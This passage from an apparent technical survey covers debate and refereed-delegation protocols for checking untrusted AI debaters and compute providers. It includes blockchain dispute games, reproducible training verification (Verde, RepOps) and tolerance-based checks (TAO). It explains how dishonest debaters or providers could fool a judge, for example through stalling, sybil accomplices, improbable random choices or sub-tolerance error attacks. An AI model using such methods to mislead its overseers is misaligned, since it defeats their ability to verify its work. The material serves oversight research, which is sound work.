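*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) gives a protocol that finds the first difference between the debaters' runs. Each debater first commits to the entire run by building a hash tree for every configuration and another tree over the roots. The judge descends from the top, always taking the leftmost branch where the debaters' hashes differ. If the hashes for the first half of the run match, every configuration in that half matches too, unless someone has found a collision. In the round-by-round protocol, a matching midpoint shows only that the debaters agree about that one configuration.

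If the machine allows more than one next step, the search can end at a step where neither debater is wrong. For example, a machine might either add 2 to its number or double it, then keep the remainder after division by 8. Starting from 1, two honest debaters might both reach 7 after three steps, and then one adds 2 to get 1 while the other doubles to get 6. Both steps are allowed. The debaters must either agree on every choice in advance or go back to the game in which only Alice names midpoints.

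Commitments work in that game too, but they rule out the strategy Bob uses in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 proof, which is to run the machine from Alice's midpoint. He can't do that if he sees only the midpoint's hash. When the disputed machine is deterministic, he can use his simpler strategy instead and compare her root with the root from the true run.

### What the judge has to assume about hashing

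The ordinary midpoint game works even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but with commitments it works only against opponents who can't find collisions. An opponent who could find them might give the true root for step m and then open it to show a false block.

Kong and colleagues define a hash function as collision-resistant if an attacker who computes for time t finds a collision with probability at most t²/2^n, where n is a security parameter. With n = 256, an attacker who can perform 2^80 operations succeeds with probability at most 2^−96. That margin is comfortable, but it rests on an assumption about the hash function, because nobody has proved that any function is collision-resistant. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

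Under this assumption, a second debater is not necessary. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, describes Joe Kilian's 1992 method, in which a single prover convinces the judge. Apart from reading the input, the judge's time is polynomial in log T and the security parameter, and does not depend on S. The much weaker single-prover bounds in the previous section apply to provers with unlimited computing power.

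Kilian's prover has to do more than run the machine and hash its memory, though. The method relies on the PCP theorem, which shows how to encode a proof so that a judge can check it by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem fails when the computation consults a black box. Two debaters can still dispute such a computation by halving, as long as the black box always gives the same answer to the same question. Rothblum's own method needs a weaker assumption than collision resistance, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, but the judge's time is again roughly proportional to S.

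### Paying the debaters

Refereed delegation fails if both servers lie. Instead of assuming that one server is honest, Kong and colleagues assume that both want to maximise their earnings minus their computing costs. If the servers disagree, the judge can settle the dispute in O(log S + log T) time, treating the length of a hash as fixed. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's earlier protocol achieved the same time but needed an honest server.

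Each debater privately commits to an answer, a running time and a root for the whole run. If the commitments match, each debater receives the cost of the computation plus a bonus b. If they differ, the judge finds the first difference and pays a much larger sum to any debater who passes the checks and nothing to one who fails.

Suppose the debaters agree to submit the same invented answer without running the machine. If a full run costs M, each would collect M + b for no work. But either of them could secretly run the machine, submit the true answer and win the dispute. The winner is paid at least 2M + 2b, which leaves at least M + 2b after the cost of the run, so breaking the agreement pays better than keeping it. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, the only equilibria are those in which both debaters do the computation honestly. The judge then only has to check that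 the two commitments match.

This result assumes the debaters can't make a binding agreement to share their payments afterwards. The payments would also have to outweigh anything a debater could gain from a false answer.

### Pointing into a full transcript

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper also contains a protocol without halving. Alice writes a transcript of the whole run, recording the bit the machine writes in each step. Bob names one step he considers wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads those entries and checks the step. In the 3x + 1 example, Alice would write 1, 4, 13, 6, 2, 7, 5, 16, 9, and Bob would point to the last number.

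If Alice's answer is false, at least one entry in her transcript doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by running the machine himself. An honest debater needs time O(T log T), as in the midpoint game. The judge needs time O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the oracle. This bound doesn't depend on S. Without an oracle, the judge's time is proportional to log T.

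The printed protocol doesn't explain how the judge knows that Bob named the right earlier entries. If the machine wrote to the same memory cell in steps 50 and 90, a lying Bob could send the judge to the entry for step 50 and make a correct later step look wrong. One solution is to use a machine whose head moves the same way on every input of a given length. The judge can then work out from the step number which earlier step last wrote each value. Any machine can be converted into this kind, but its run becomes about log T times longer.

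The table compares the three methods for a run of 2^40 steps on the machine with 8.6 gigabytes of memory, assuming the machine writes one bit per step. It leaves out the conversion just described.

| | Midpoint game | Halving with hash trees | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Debaters write | 344 gigabytes | 6 kilobytes | 137 gigabytes |
| Judge reads | 17 gigabytes | 6 kilobytes | A few hundred bits |
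| Extra assumption | None | Nobody can find collisions | Alice can't alter the transcript |

With memory this large, the full transcript is shorter than the forty midpoints. With 1,000-bit configurations, the midpoints would be far shorter.

### Questioning separate copies

Alice must not be able to change the transcript after Bob has pointed to a step. Somebody else could store it, or she could commit to it with a hash tree. If the debaters are computer programs, the judge can also cross-examine Alice by questioning separate copies of her, so nobody has to write the transcript down. For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest rerunning it with the earlier messages removed.

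In the 3x + 1 example, suppose Bob disputes step eight. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the number after step seven and another for the number after step eight, and neither copy knows what the other has to answer. Each answer can then depend only on the step number, so Alice's possible answers form a fixed list that starts with 1 and ends with 9, and at least one step in that list is wrong. If the judge asked a single copy for both numbers, it could answer 14 and 9, which form a valid step.

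Bob can also question copies of Alice without the judge seeing the exchange. When the machine is deterministic, he can find a wrong step among 2^40 with forty questions, by comparing each answer with the true run and halving the range of steps left to search.

The transcript can now be exponentially long, because Alice's copies only have to answer questions about single entries. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in a 2020 write-up on debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit it with extending debates from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a witness of up to exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time. Alice's copies can answer questions about any part of the witness or the transcript of the check, and Bob needs only polynomially many bits to name a location in either.

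The earlier argument that debates cannot go beyond PSPACE assumed that each debater sees everything said so far, so it does not apply here. Cross-examination makes the judge more powerful only if the copies can't coordinate. The honest debater must also be consistent, because a true claim could look false if two copies answer the same question differently. For the hardest problems in NEXP, the honest debater would need an exponential amount of computation.

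### How few bits the judge has to read

In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge has to read to decide it correctly under optimal play. The count includes bits of both the input and the debate, and the judge can choose which bit to read next based on the bits already read. The debate can be any length.

Their main bound uses circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of two bits, such as "and" or "or". Its size is the number of gates. If a circuit of size s solves a problem, the judge has to read at most

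log₂ s + 3

bits. To see why, suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 1. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if she has written 0 there. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then its value and its two inputs. For a circuit with 1,024 gates, this comes to 13 bits. Everyone knows in advance which gates feed which, so Bob cannot misdirect the judge as he could with the transcript of a machine.

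For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead take turns following wires from the output back to an input. The judge reads one bit for each level and then the input bit the debaters reach.

The next step applies the same trick to the judge's own computation. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads everything and runs in polynomial time, so a circuit of polynomial size can do the judge's work. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob names one gate. A new judge checks only that gate. If the old judge's circuit has m gates, the new judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) for an input of n bits.

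Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and an advice string of polynomial length. The advice can depend only on the input's length, and it may be uncomputable.

One direction follows from replacing the judge, since debates with a polynomial-time judge already decide everything in PSPACE, and the advice can be built into the circuit. For the other direction, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, where a is a constant, could look at fewer than n^a positions, because each bit read can send the judge to one of two places. The debaters can skip any round the judge could never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list what the judge does after every possible sequence of bits. With this table as advice,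 the debate becomes an ordinary one with a polynomial-time judge.

Letting the judge toss coins would hardly reduce how much it has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, a judge who may err a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) describes an older result by Anne Condon and colleagues, in which a judge who tosses coins decides every problem in PSPACE while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. The two results are compatible because Condon and colleagues don't count bits of the input, which the judge may read in full.

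### Does a million-bit input need only 20 bits of reading?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a lower bound of log₂ n queries, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. A judge who reads fewer bits cannot reach every position in the input, and so cannot decide a problem whose answer depends on all of them. Their conclusion states that around 20 queries are also enough for a million bits, however complex the problem, but their theorems do not establish this.

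The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that does the original judge's work. For a million-bit input, it gives:

| Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits the new judge reads |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |

Suppose the midpoint game is played on a machine whose configurations are as long as its input, so S = n, and that T = 2^S. Alice's midpoints then total n² bits. A circuit that finds the endpoints of the last interval needs about six gates for each of those bits, or about 6 × 10^12 gates when n = 10^6, so the new judge reads 46 bits. This is still very little, but it is more than twice the stated figure.

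The true minimum could still be close to 20, and this would be hard to rule out. Proving that some problem in NP requires at least log₂ n + 6 bits, or about 26 here, would also prove that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for problems in NP is about 5n gates, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

These counts exclude what the debaters have to write. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, Alice has to write 10^18 gate values, about 125 petabytes, so that the judge can read 63 bits.

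## Systems that settle disputes over real programs by bisection

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described their protocol for Turing machines, but they also built a prototype, Quin, that handles disputes about Windows programs on x86 processors. A configuration of such a program is the contents of memory and the processor's registers, and the natural choice for a step is one machine instruction. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, they report experiments with several parameter settings on live cloud servers and conclude that the protocol is efficient for both the servers and the client.

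In Quin, the judge is a client who has hired a few servers. Later systems let strangers dispute results worth billions of dollars, and they need rules, missing from the theory, about time, money and large numbers of participants.

### A contract as the judge

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep consistent by each repeating every computation on it. This makes programs stored on the blockchain, called contracts, hard to tamper with but expensive to run. Ethereum, a large blockchain, charges a fee (gas) for every operation. An optimistic rollup avoids most of these fees by processing transactions elsewhere and posting only a commitment to the result. The result stands unless somebody disputes it before a deadline. If somebody does, a contract on Ethereum acts as the judge. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces three such systems, Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism,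 back to refereed delegation.

Base, another rollup, divides its dispute system into a program, a virtual machine and a game. The program recomputes the disputed result from data on Ethereum. The virtual machine is a simulated processor simple enough for the contract to check any one of its instructions. The game narrows the dispute to a single instruction.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes Arbitrum's original game, deployed in 2020. This game is the midpoint game with hashes in place of configurations, except that the player defending the result has to prove the last step to the contract.

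In theory a debater can take any amount of time over a move, but a contract has to set deadlines, because a debater who is about to lose would otherwise stop playing. The deadlines also have to leave room for censorship, since an attacker may be able to keep an honest debater's messages off the blockchain for a while. Arbitrum's designers allow for about a week of this in total. If every move had its own deadline of a week, a liar could stretch a forty-round game to forty weeks by stalling before each midpoint. Arbitrum used chess clocks instead. Each player gets one allowance of time for the whole game, about a week plus a few hours, and it runs down only when that player has to move. The designers call this allowance the challenge period, and a game can last at most two of them.

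Players can also save moves by dividing the interval into k parts instead of two, as in Truebit. Arbitrum makes the players swap roles as well. A challenger who disputes one part has to give the configuration it should end in and divide it into k smaller parts, which the other player then challenges. Over 2^40 steps, ordinary halving takes 80 moves, two in each round. With k = 32 and swapped roles, eight divisions are enough. But swapping roles requires an honest challenger to supply correct configurations as well as choose which part to dispute.

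### Deposits and many challengers

If anyone may join a dispute, an attacker can join under many names. Rollups make this expensive by requiring a deposit with each claim. Anyone who makes a false claim loses the deposit, and the contract can use the money to cover the winner's costs.

Deposits alone do not stop an attacker from delaying the result. A debater on the true side loses after a single wrong midpoint, so an attacker can defend the truth and lose on purpose. The original Arbitrum system let each player take part in only one game at a time. An attacker with N deposits could put one on a false claim and the rest on the true one. The false claimant would then play the accomplices one after another, and each would lose as slowly as the clocks allowed. This would delay the result by about 2N challenge periods, or roughly twenty weeks with ten deposits.

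Running all the games at once would remove the delay, but ten honest and ten dishonest players would then play 100 games. Every honest player would also need a separate deposit, because none could rely on the others being honest. Arbitrum instead let only a short list of well-known parties take part.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* closed this loophole in 2022 by requiring players to commit to the entire run at the start. Each later midpoint must come with a proof that it belongs to the committed run. A player who has committed to the true run can no longer make a wrong move. They can still stop responding, but then any honest player can make the next move, so one deposit can cover all the honest players.

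Committing to every configuration in a run of 2^55 steps would take 2^55 hashes, far too many to be practical. BoLD, Arbitrum's replacement protocol, therefore works in levels. In Alvarez and colleagues' example, players first commit to configurations 2^25 steps apart, which takes 2^30 hashes. Once they narrow the dispute to one stretch of 2^25 steps, they commit to every configuration inside it. The deployed protocol has three levels. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the players first find the block of transactions they disagree about, then search within it until they reach a single instruction.

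*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) proposes another design, in which claims compete in small groups over many short rounds. A claim whose defender runs out of time is eliminated only after more timeouts than a week of censorship could explain, because the attacker may have blocked the defender's messages. The last step covers many instructions, and a player proves it to the contract cryptographically, so the contract does not have to execute it.

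| System | How players meet | Time to finish | What the honest side commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Arbitrum | One game per player at a time | About two challenge periods per attacking deposit | One deposit per honest player |
| BoLD | All false claims at once | At most two challenge periods | Deposits and gas in proportion to the attacker's |
| *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* | Knockout tournament | With one level, grows with the logarithm of the number of claims | A few deposits, one match at a time |
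| Dave | Small groups, many rounds | Two to five challenge periods | Grows with the logarithm of the attacker's losses |

The published comparisons come from competitors. Nehab and colleagues work for Cartesi, which develops Dave. They cite 2024 estimates that under BoLD's settings the honest side needs funds worth at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose, and at least 51% under Optimism's rules, which require a deposit for every move. Alvarez and colleagues, who work for Arbitrum's developer, calculate that eight false claims could delay Cartesi's earlier tournament for five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. Dave's worst case for 4,096 false claims, in groups of eight, is 23 days, or 39 if the attacker also uses the full week of censorship. These figures mostly follow from each system's rules and seem plausible, but each side has chosen a comparison that favors its own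 system.

### Disputes played and flaws found

BoLD has run on Ethereum's main network since 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attack on it could put about $10 billion of assets at stake. The honest side needs at most about 60 moves in a challenge, each using about half a million units of gas, for a total of about 30 million units, the capacity of a single Ethereum block at the time. The contract therefore does little work, and nearly all of the delay comes from the time allowed in case moves are censored.

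Counts of real disputes on the main networks are hard to find. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays recorded games, but only from Arbitrum Sepolia, a test network. Most of the public evidence about how these systems fail comes from audits.

Optimism has the best-documented record. In 2024 it opened its disputes to everyone, but on 16 August, according to ForkLog, it announced a return to trusted participants. According to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*, auditors had found two high-severity flaws, and nobody had exploited any of the flaws. One of the audits, a contest run by Code4rena (2024), found 16 vulnerabilities, five of them high severity on Code4rena's own scale, in six contracts totalling 1,847 lines of code.

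Some of the flaws were in the virtual machine, not the game. Optimism's *Upgrade Proposal #10* describes one in which a request for memory could wrap around to address zero and give access to the program's own code. The proof that the honest side wins does not cover such flaws, because it takes the rules for a single step as given. If those rules are wrong, the game upholds a wrong result. The proposal also states that Optimism trusts the compiler that translates its program into virtual machine instructions, so the system's guarantees do not cover compiler errors.

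Other flaws affected the rules that theory leaves out. Hacken's *Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes* includes one in the chess clock's logic. Many of the flaws in the game itself appear only at its last level. Reaching that level requires deposits of about 300 ETH (Ethereum's currency), according to Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure*, and an attacker who loses forfeits them.

Optimism has other safeguards besides the game. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*, which describes two later flaws that an upgrade has since fixed, says that Optimism's security approach assumes bugs exist. Monitoring software looks for games with wrong outcomes, and a waiting period follows each verdict. Operators can overrule the judge by cancelling a game or returning to trusted participants.

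### Verde: from a training run to one operator

Verde applies refereed delegation to neural networks. A client hires two or more providers to train a model, and at least one of them has to be honest.

Arun and colleagues treat the training run as a machine with very large steps. A configuration consists of the model's weights and the optimizer's state, a record of past updates that the training method uses to compute the next one. Each step processes one batch of data and updates the weights and the optimizer's state. Hashing a configuration takes about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. Hashing after every step would be slow, so providers save and hash a limited number of checkpoints.

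Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and the providers save 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 400 steps. If their final results differ, each sends the judge all 20 hashes, and the judge finds the first pair that differs. The providers rerun those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then rerun 20 of these steps and hash the result of each one. At this point the judge knows the first step on which they disagree, and each provider has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run. In general, with N checkpoints per level, the repeated fraction is

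1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1),

which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. For the eight-billion-parameter model, 20 sets of weights take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 sets take up a few terabytes.

Within each level, Verde sends every checkpoint hash in one round instead of using binary search. Arun and colleagues explain that this is more efficient with fewer than 100 checkpoints. A hundred 32-byte hashes take up 3,200 bytes, while a binary search would need about seven rounds of messages. Binary search helps a lot when each configuration takes a lot of work to produce or send, but here the providers have already produced the configurations and the hashes are small.

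One training step is still too much work for the judge, since it requires loading the whole model. Verde therefore breaks the step into operators, such as a matrix multiplication or the addition of two arrays. The operators form a graph that covers computing the model's output, working out how the weights should change, and updating them. For each operator, a provider records the operation, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint's hash is the root of a tree built over these records, so the records a provider gives for a step must match its hash for the checkpoint.

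The judge looks for the first record that differs. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the judge compares their records with the model that the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input, the judge traces it back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operator, on which both agree.
- If they disagree only about an output, the judge recomputes that operator.

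Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The judge can reduce this further by splitting a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

The main alternative is a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the program correctly. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

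### Why honest machines disagree

Verde works only if honest providers get identical results down to the last bit, and ordinary hardware does not guarantee this. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split it differently.

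*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) lists further reasons why the same program can give different results on different machines. Some machines compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random-number generators on different hardware produce different sequences from the same seed. The "deterministic mode" in machine-learning software makes a program repeatable on one machine, but does not make two kinds of machine produce the same results.

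Such small differences make a search for the first disagreement unreliable, because two arrays that differ only in the last digit of one number have completely different hashes. Suppose Alice and Bob train on different GPUs, and their results differ slightly from the first step on. The judge compares the hashes at the halfway point, sees that they differ and turns to the first half. The same thing happens in every round, so the search always ends at step one, even if Alice cheated at step 5,000. Neither debater did anything wrong at step one, and whichever of them uses hardware like the judge's will win.

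### Making every machine round alike

One solution is to make all machines perform the operations in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps to do this. Each number in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps computes different sums in parallel but adds up the terms of each sum one at a time, in a fixed order.

This makes the calculation slower. For large matrix products, the paper's introduction gives an overhead of under 30%, but its detailed measurements are higher, at about 35% on one GPU (a T4) and 60–70% on another (an RTX 3090). For whole models, the extra time compared with standard PyTorch software was:

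| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |

The often-quoted overhead of about 60% applies to one model on one GPU. The client also has to pay at least two providers, which at least doubles the total cost.

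In September 2026 the same company, Gensyn, published Open-1B, a language model that it had trained entirely with a later version of RepOps. The run took 80,957 steps over about a month on 48 GPUs, and was roughly five times slower than optimized PyTorch on the same machines. The overhead is much larger than Verde's, partly because Donaghy and colleagues compared their program with PyTorch at 16-bit precision, which is faster than the 32-bit precision that Verde used for both programs. On a single eight-GPU machine at 16 bits, the reproducible version was 12 times slower. Donaghy and colleagues reduced the gap by training with 8-bit arithmetic, which made the model slightly less accurate.

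Anyone can replay a step of this run on ordinary hardware, such as a laptop's processor, and compare the result with the published hash. The plan is to have many volunteers check individual steps, without a debate, until they have covered the whole run. Until then, a single dishonest step could go unnoticed, because there is no opponent who has rerun everything and can point to it.

Arun and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in which providers compute at higher precision, round the results, and record how they rounded the borderline cases. It slows training by 20–40% for GPT-2 and needs about 18 megabytes of these records for each step of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It also assumes that hardware differences affect only the extra digits.

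### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the game to allow for differences between machines' results. The provider divides the model's operators into N consecutive pieces and commits to the values that pass between them. A challenger reruns the pieces and names the first one whose output differs from the challenger's own by more than a set tolerance. They repeat this on the named piece until one operator remains. As in the midpoint game, only one side states intermediate values, and the other selects which piece to dispute.

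To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU with 50 inputs, recorded how far the results differed at each operator, and multiplied the largest differences by three. They also calculated theoretical limits on rounding error, which for language models were 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured tolerances. In the last round, the judge can reject an output whose error exceeds the theoretical limit. If the error is within that limit, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the measured tolerance. This requires most of the committee to be honest, an assumption that refereed delegation was designed to avoid.

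The method adds about 0.3% to the time needed to run an eight-billion-parameter model. With two-way splitting, a dispute requires the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as one run of the model. For BERT-large, an older language model, splitting into 12 pieces instead of two reduces the number of rounds from about 11 to three.

The proof that the exact midpoint game works relies on a false claim always having a false half, which may not hold if the judge tolerates small errors. Suppose the judge accepts any step whose result is within 1 of the correct value. Alice can be off by 1 in the same direction in each of eight steps and finish 8 away from the correct answer. Bob can see that her answer is wrong, but the judge will accept any step he challenges.

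Yao and colleagues tested whether a cheating provider could exploit this by adding many small errors, each within the tolerance, to change a model's prediction. They used optimization to search for the most damaging errors in two language models and an image classifier. No attack succeeded under the measured tolerances or under tolerances two or three times looser. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the eight-billion-parameter model succeeded under theoretical limits that honest rounding errors should exceed less than 0.1% of the time. Under worst-case limits, 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large succeeded when the target was among the most likely alternative answers. Protection against these attacks therefore depends on tight tolerances rather than on the structure of the game.

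Tight tolerances could also lead to false accusations. None occurred in tests on 1,000 honest inputs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Honest providers whose hardware differs from the four GPUs used in the calibration might be falsely accused more often. The experiments also covered only running a trained model. During training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small errors can build up over thousands of steps. The attack results do not show that a tolerance would be safe there.

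## Steps that involve chance or human judgement

Engineers can remove rounding noise by making every machine add numbers in the same order, but this does not help with steps that depend on a person's opinion or on true randomness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. A program can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement.

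"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023) models a human judgement as a single step in which the machine sends a yes-or-no query to an oracle. The oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings.

### Asking a black box

Bisection still works when some steps get their answers from an outside source, such as a person, provided that the same question always gets the same answer. The proof doesn't depend on how a step gets its answer. If the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step, such as the claim "this study has a clear flaw", the judge asks a person.

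The debaters also need the oracle's answers, because they have to run the machine. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this doesn't use up human time, because the debaters predict what a person would say and only the judge puts a question to a real person.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The theorem that debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE relativises, but the corresponding theorem for a single prover, IP = PSPACE, does not. With some oracles, a single prover can no longer convince the judge of everything that a machine with polynomial memory can work out. This surprised complexity theorists, and Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* looks at why the then-new results on interactive proofs behave this way.

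In the earlier sum-check example, the judge caught Alice by evaluating a polynomial at x = 10, although x was supposed to be 0 or 1. The judge could do this because the computation was a known formula. The single-prover method doesn't work when the computation relies on an oracle, such as human judgement, because an oracle answers only questions written in zeros and ones. If the third bit of a study's description were 10, the description would have no meaning, so nobody could judge whether the study was flawed.

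Parity is a simple case where relying on a single prover fails. Suppose a computation uses the answers to 2^20 (about a million) unrelated yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a lying prover needs to misreport only one, and a judge who checks 1,000 answers at random will catch the lie about one time in a thousand. With two debaters, twenty rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single question, which the judge can then ask.

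Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can handle all computations of this kind. Chen and colleagues' own methods handle two exceptions. The first is a computation whose output stays correct when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The second is a computation whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle has a value at points like 10, and the judge needs to query it only once. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but there is no known way to do this for a person's judgement.

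Halving carries over to oracles more easily than some other results about debate. Russell and Sundaram had to study separately how an oracle affects debates in which the judge tosses coins and reads only a few bits (*The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace*, 1993). The 2026 bounds on how little a judge has to read assume gates with two inputs, but if Bob can point to a gate that stands for a question to a person, the judge has to read the whole question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of such questions on the judge's total budget as an open problem.

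### A hundred heads in a row

Chance causes more trouble because a configuration can then have several possible successors. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin 100 times and counts the heads. Alice claims that it counted 100, with 50 at the halfway point. Both halves are possible, so Bob can't identify either as false. Whichever he picks, the game ends with the claim that a single toss came up heads. The judge has to accept that claim because a fair coin can come up heads, even though the probability of 100 heads is 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31.

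Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a dishonest Alice can exploit their protocol by choosing the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. She proves that some path leads to her result, as in the game for nondeterministic machines, but the judge wants to know what usually happens.

The judge can't reject a run just for being improbable, because every particular sequence of 100 tosses is as improbable as 100 heads. Bob needs to show that the run is unusual in some respect that matters. Here he can point to the number of heads, since fair coins give between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If the machine instead sounds an alarm after one particular irregular sequence, Alice can claim that sequence, and the number of heads will look normal. Bob would then have to count how many tosses match the alarm sequence. Irving and colleagues doubt that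 a revealing measure always exists.

Another option considered was to let Bob show a second run, such as one with 49 heads, that is just as plausible as Alice's and leads to a different answer. But a dishonest debater could do the same, answering an honest debater's typical run with a very unusual one.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

The simplest fix is to make the random numbers part of the question. Programs usually compute their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same run. Once the seed is fixed, the machine is deterministic and halving works again. In the coin example, the question would include a list of 100 tosses, and Alice would have to give the count for that list.

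Irving and colleagues thought that practical AI systems would probably be unable to learn this game, especially if the simulated environment is chaotic. A model trained on weather records might know that rain is 30% likely, but to know whether it rains on day 500 of the simulation with seed 8,241,977, it would have to run that simulation exactly, because in a chaotic system a tiny error soon grows large enough to change the result.

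The objection seems decisive for debaters who rely on learned intuition, but much weaker for debaters who can run the program. They can fix the random seed, which makes the dispute an ordinary deterministic one, although one seed gives only one sample and the judge may need several. Human answers are harder to deal with, because if a person would say yes three times out of four, no seed determines which answer they give next.

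In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) have the judge draw a single random number for the entire outcome. The parties put all possible outcomes in a fixed order, and the debaters report the outcome at which the running total of probability passes the judge's number. Suppose the outcome is the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, ordered from fewest to most, and the judge draws 0.3. The probability of at most 46 heads is 0.242, and that of at most 47 is 0.309, so the outcome is 47. Alice could get 100 heads only if the judge's number fell in the top 8 × 10^-31 of the range from 0 to 1.

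If the debaters disagree about a running total of probabilities, they can settle the dispute by repeatedly halving the sum, as in the prime-counting game, until one outcome remains and the judge looks up its exact probability. The judge must be able to do this for any outcome, and the debaters generally need exponential time to compute the sums.

### Drawing each random step together

Irving and colleagues left open whether there was a natural debate protocol for random simulations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave one in 2023. It is for machines that consult a random oracle and output 1 either more than two thirds of the time or less than one third of the time. Alice claims the former and Bob disputes it. They go through the transcript from the first bit to the last:

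1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither debater can choose a number after seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
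4. Bob lets the bit stand or stops the debate.
5. If Bob stops, the judge puts the question behind that bit to the oracle many times. Alice wins if the share of yeses is close enough to her probability, and Bob wins if it is not.
6. If Bob never stops, the last bit of the transcript decides the debate.

For a fair coin, Alice should give 0.5 as the probability of heads. If the debaters pick 0.83 and 0.42, the sum is 1.25. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.25, which is below 0.5, so the toss is heads. If either debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other does, so an honest Bob can keep the toss fair on his own.

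Alice can no longer produce 100 heads at will. If she states 0.5 each time, she gets 100 heads only as often as a fair coin would. If she states 0.9 to improve her chances, Bob stops the debate, the judge tosses the coin many times, and about half the tosses come up heads.

The debater has to state the probability of heads before the random number is drawn. The result is heads if the number falls below her stated probability, and tails otherwise. If she knew the number was 0.5003, she could say 0.501 to get heads or 0.5 to get tails, and the judge would need a huge sample to tell those two probabilities apart.

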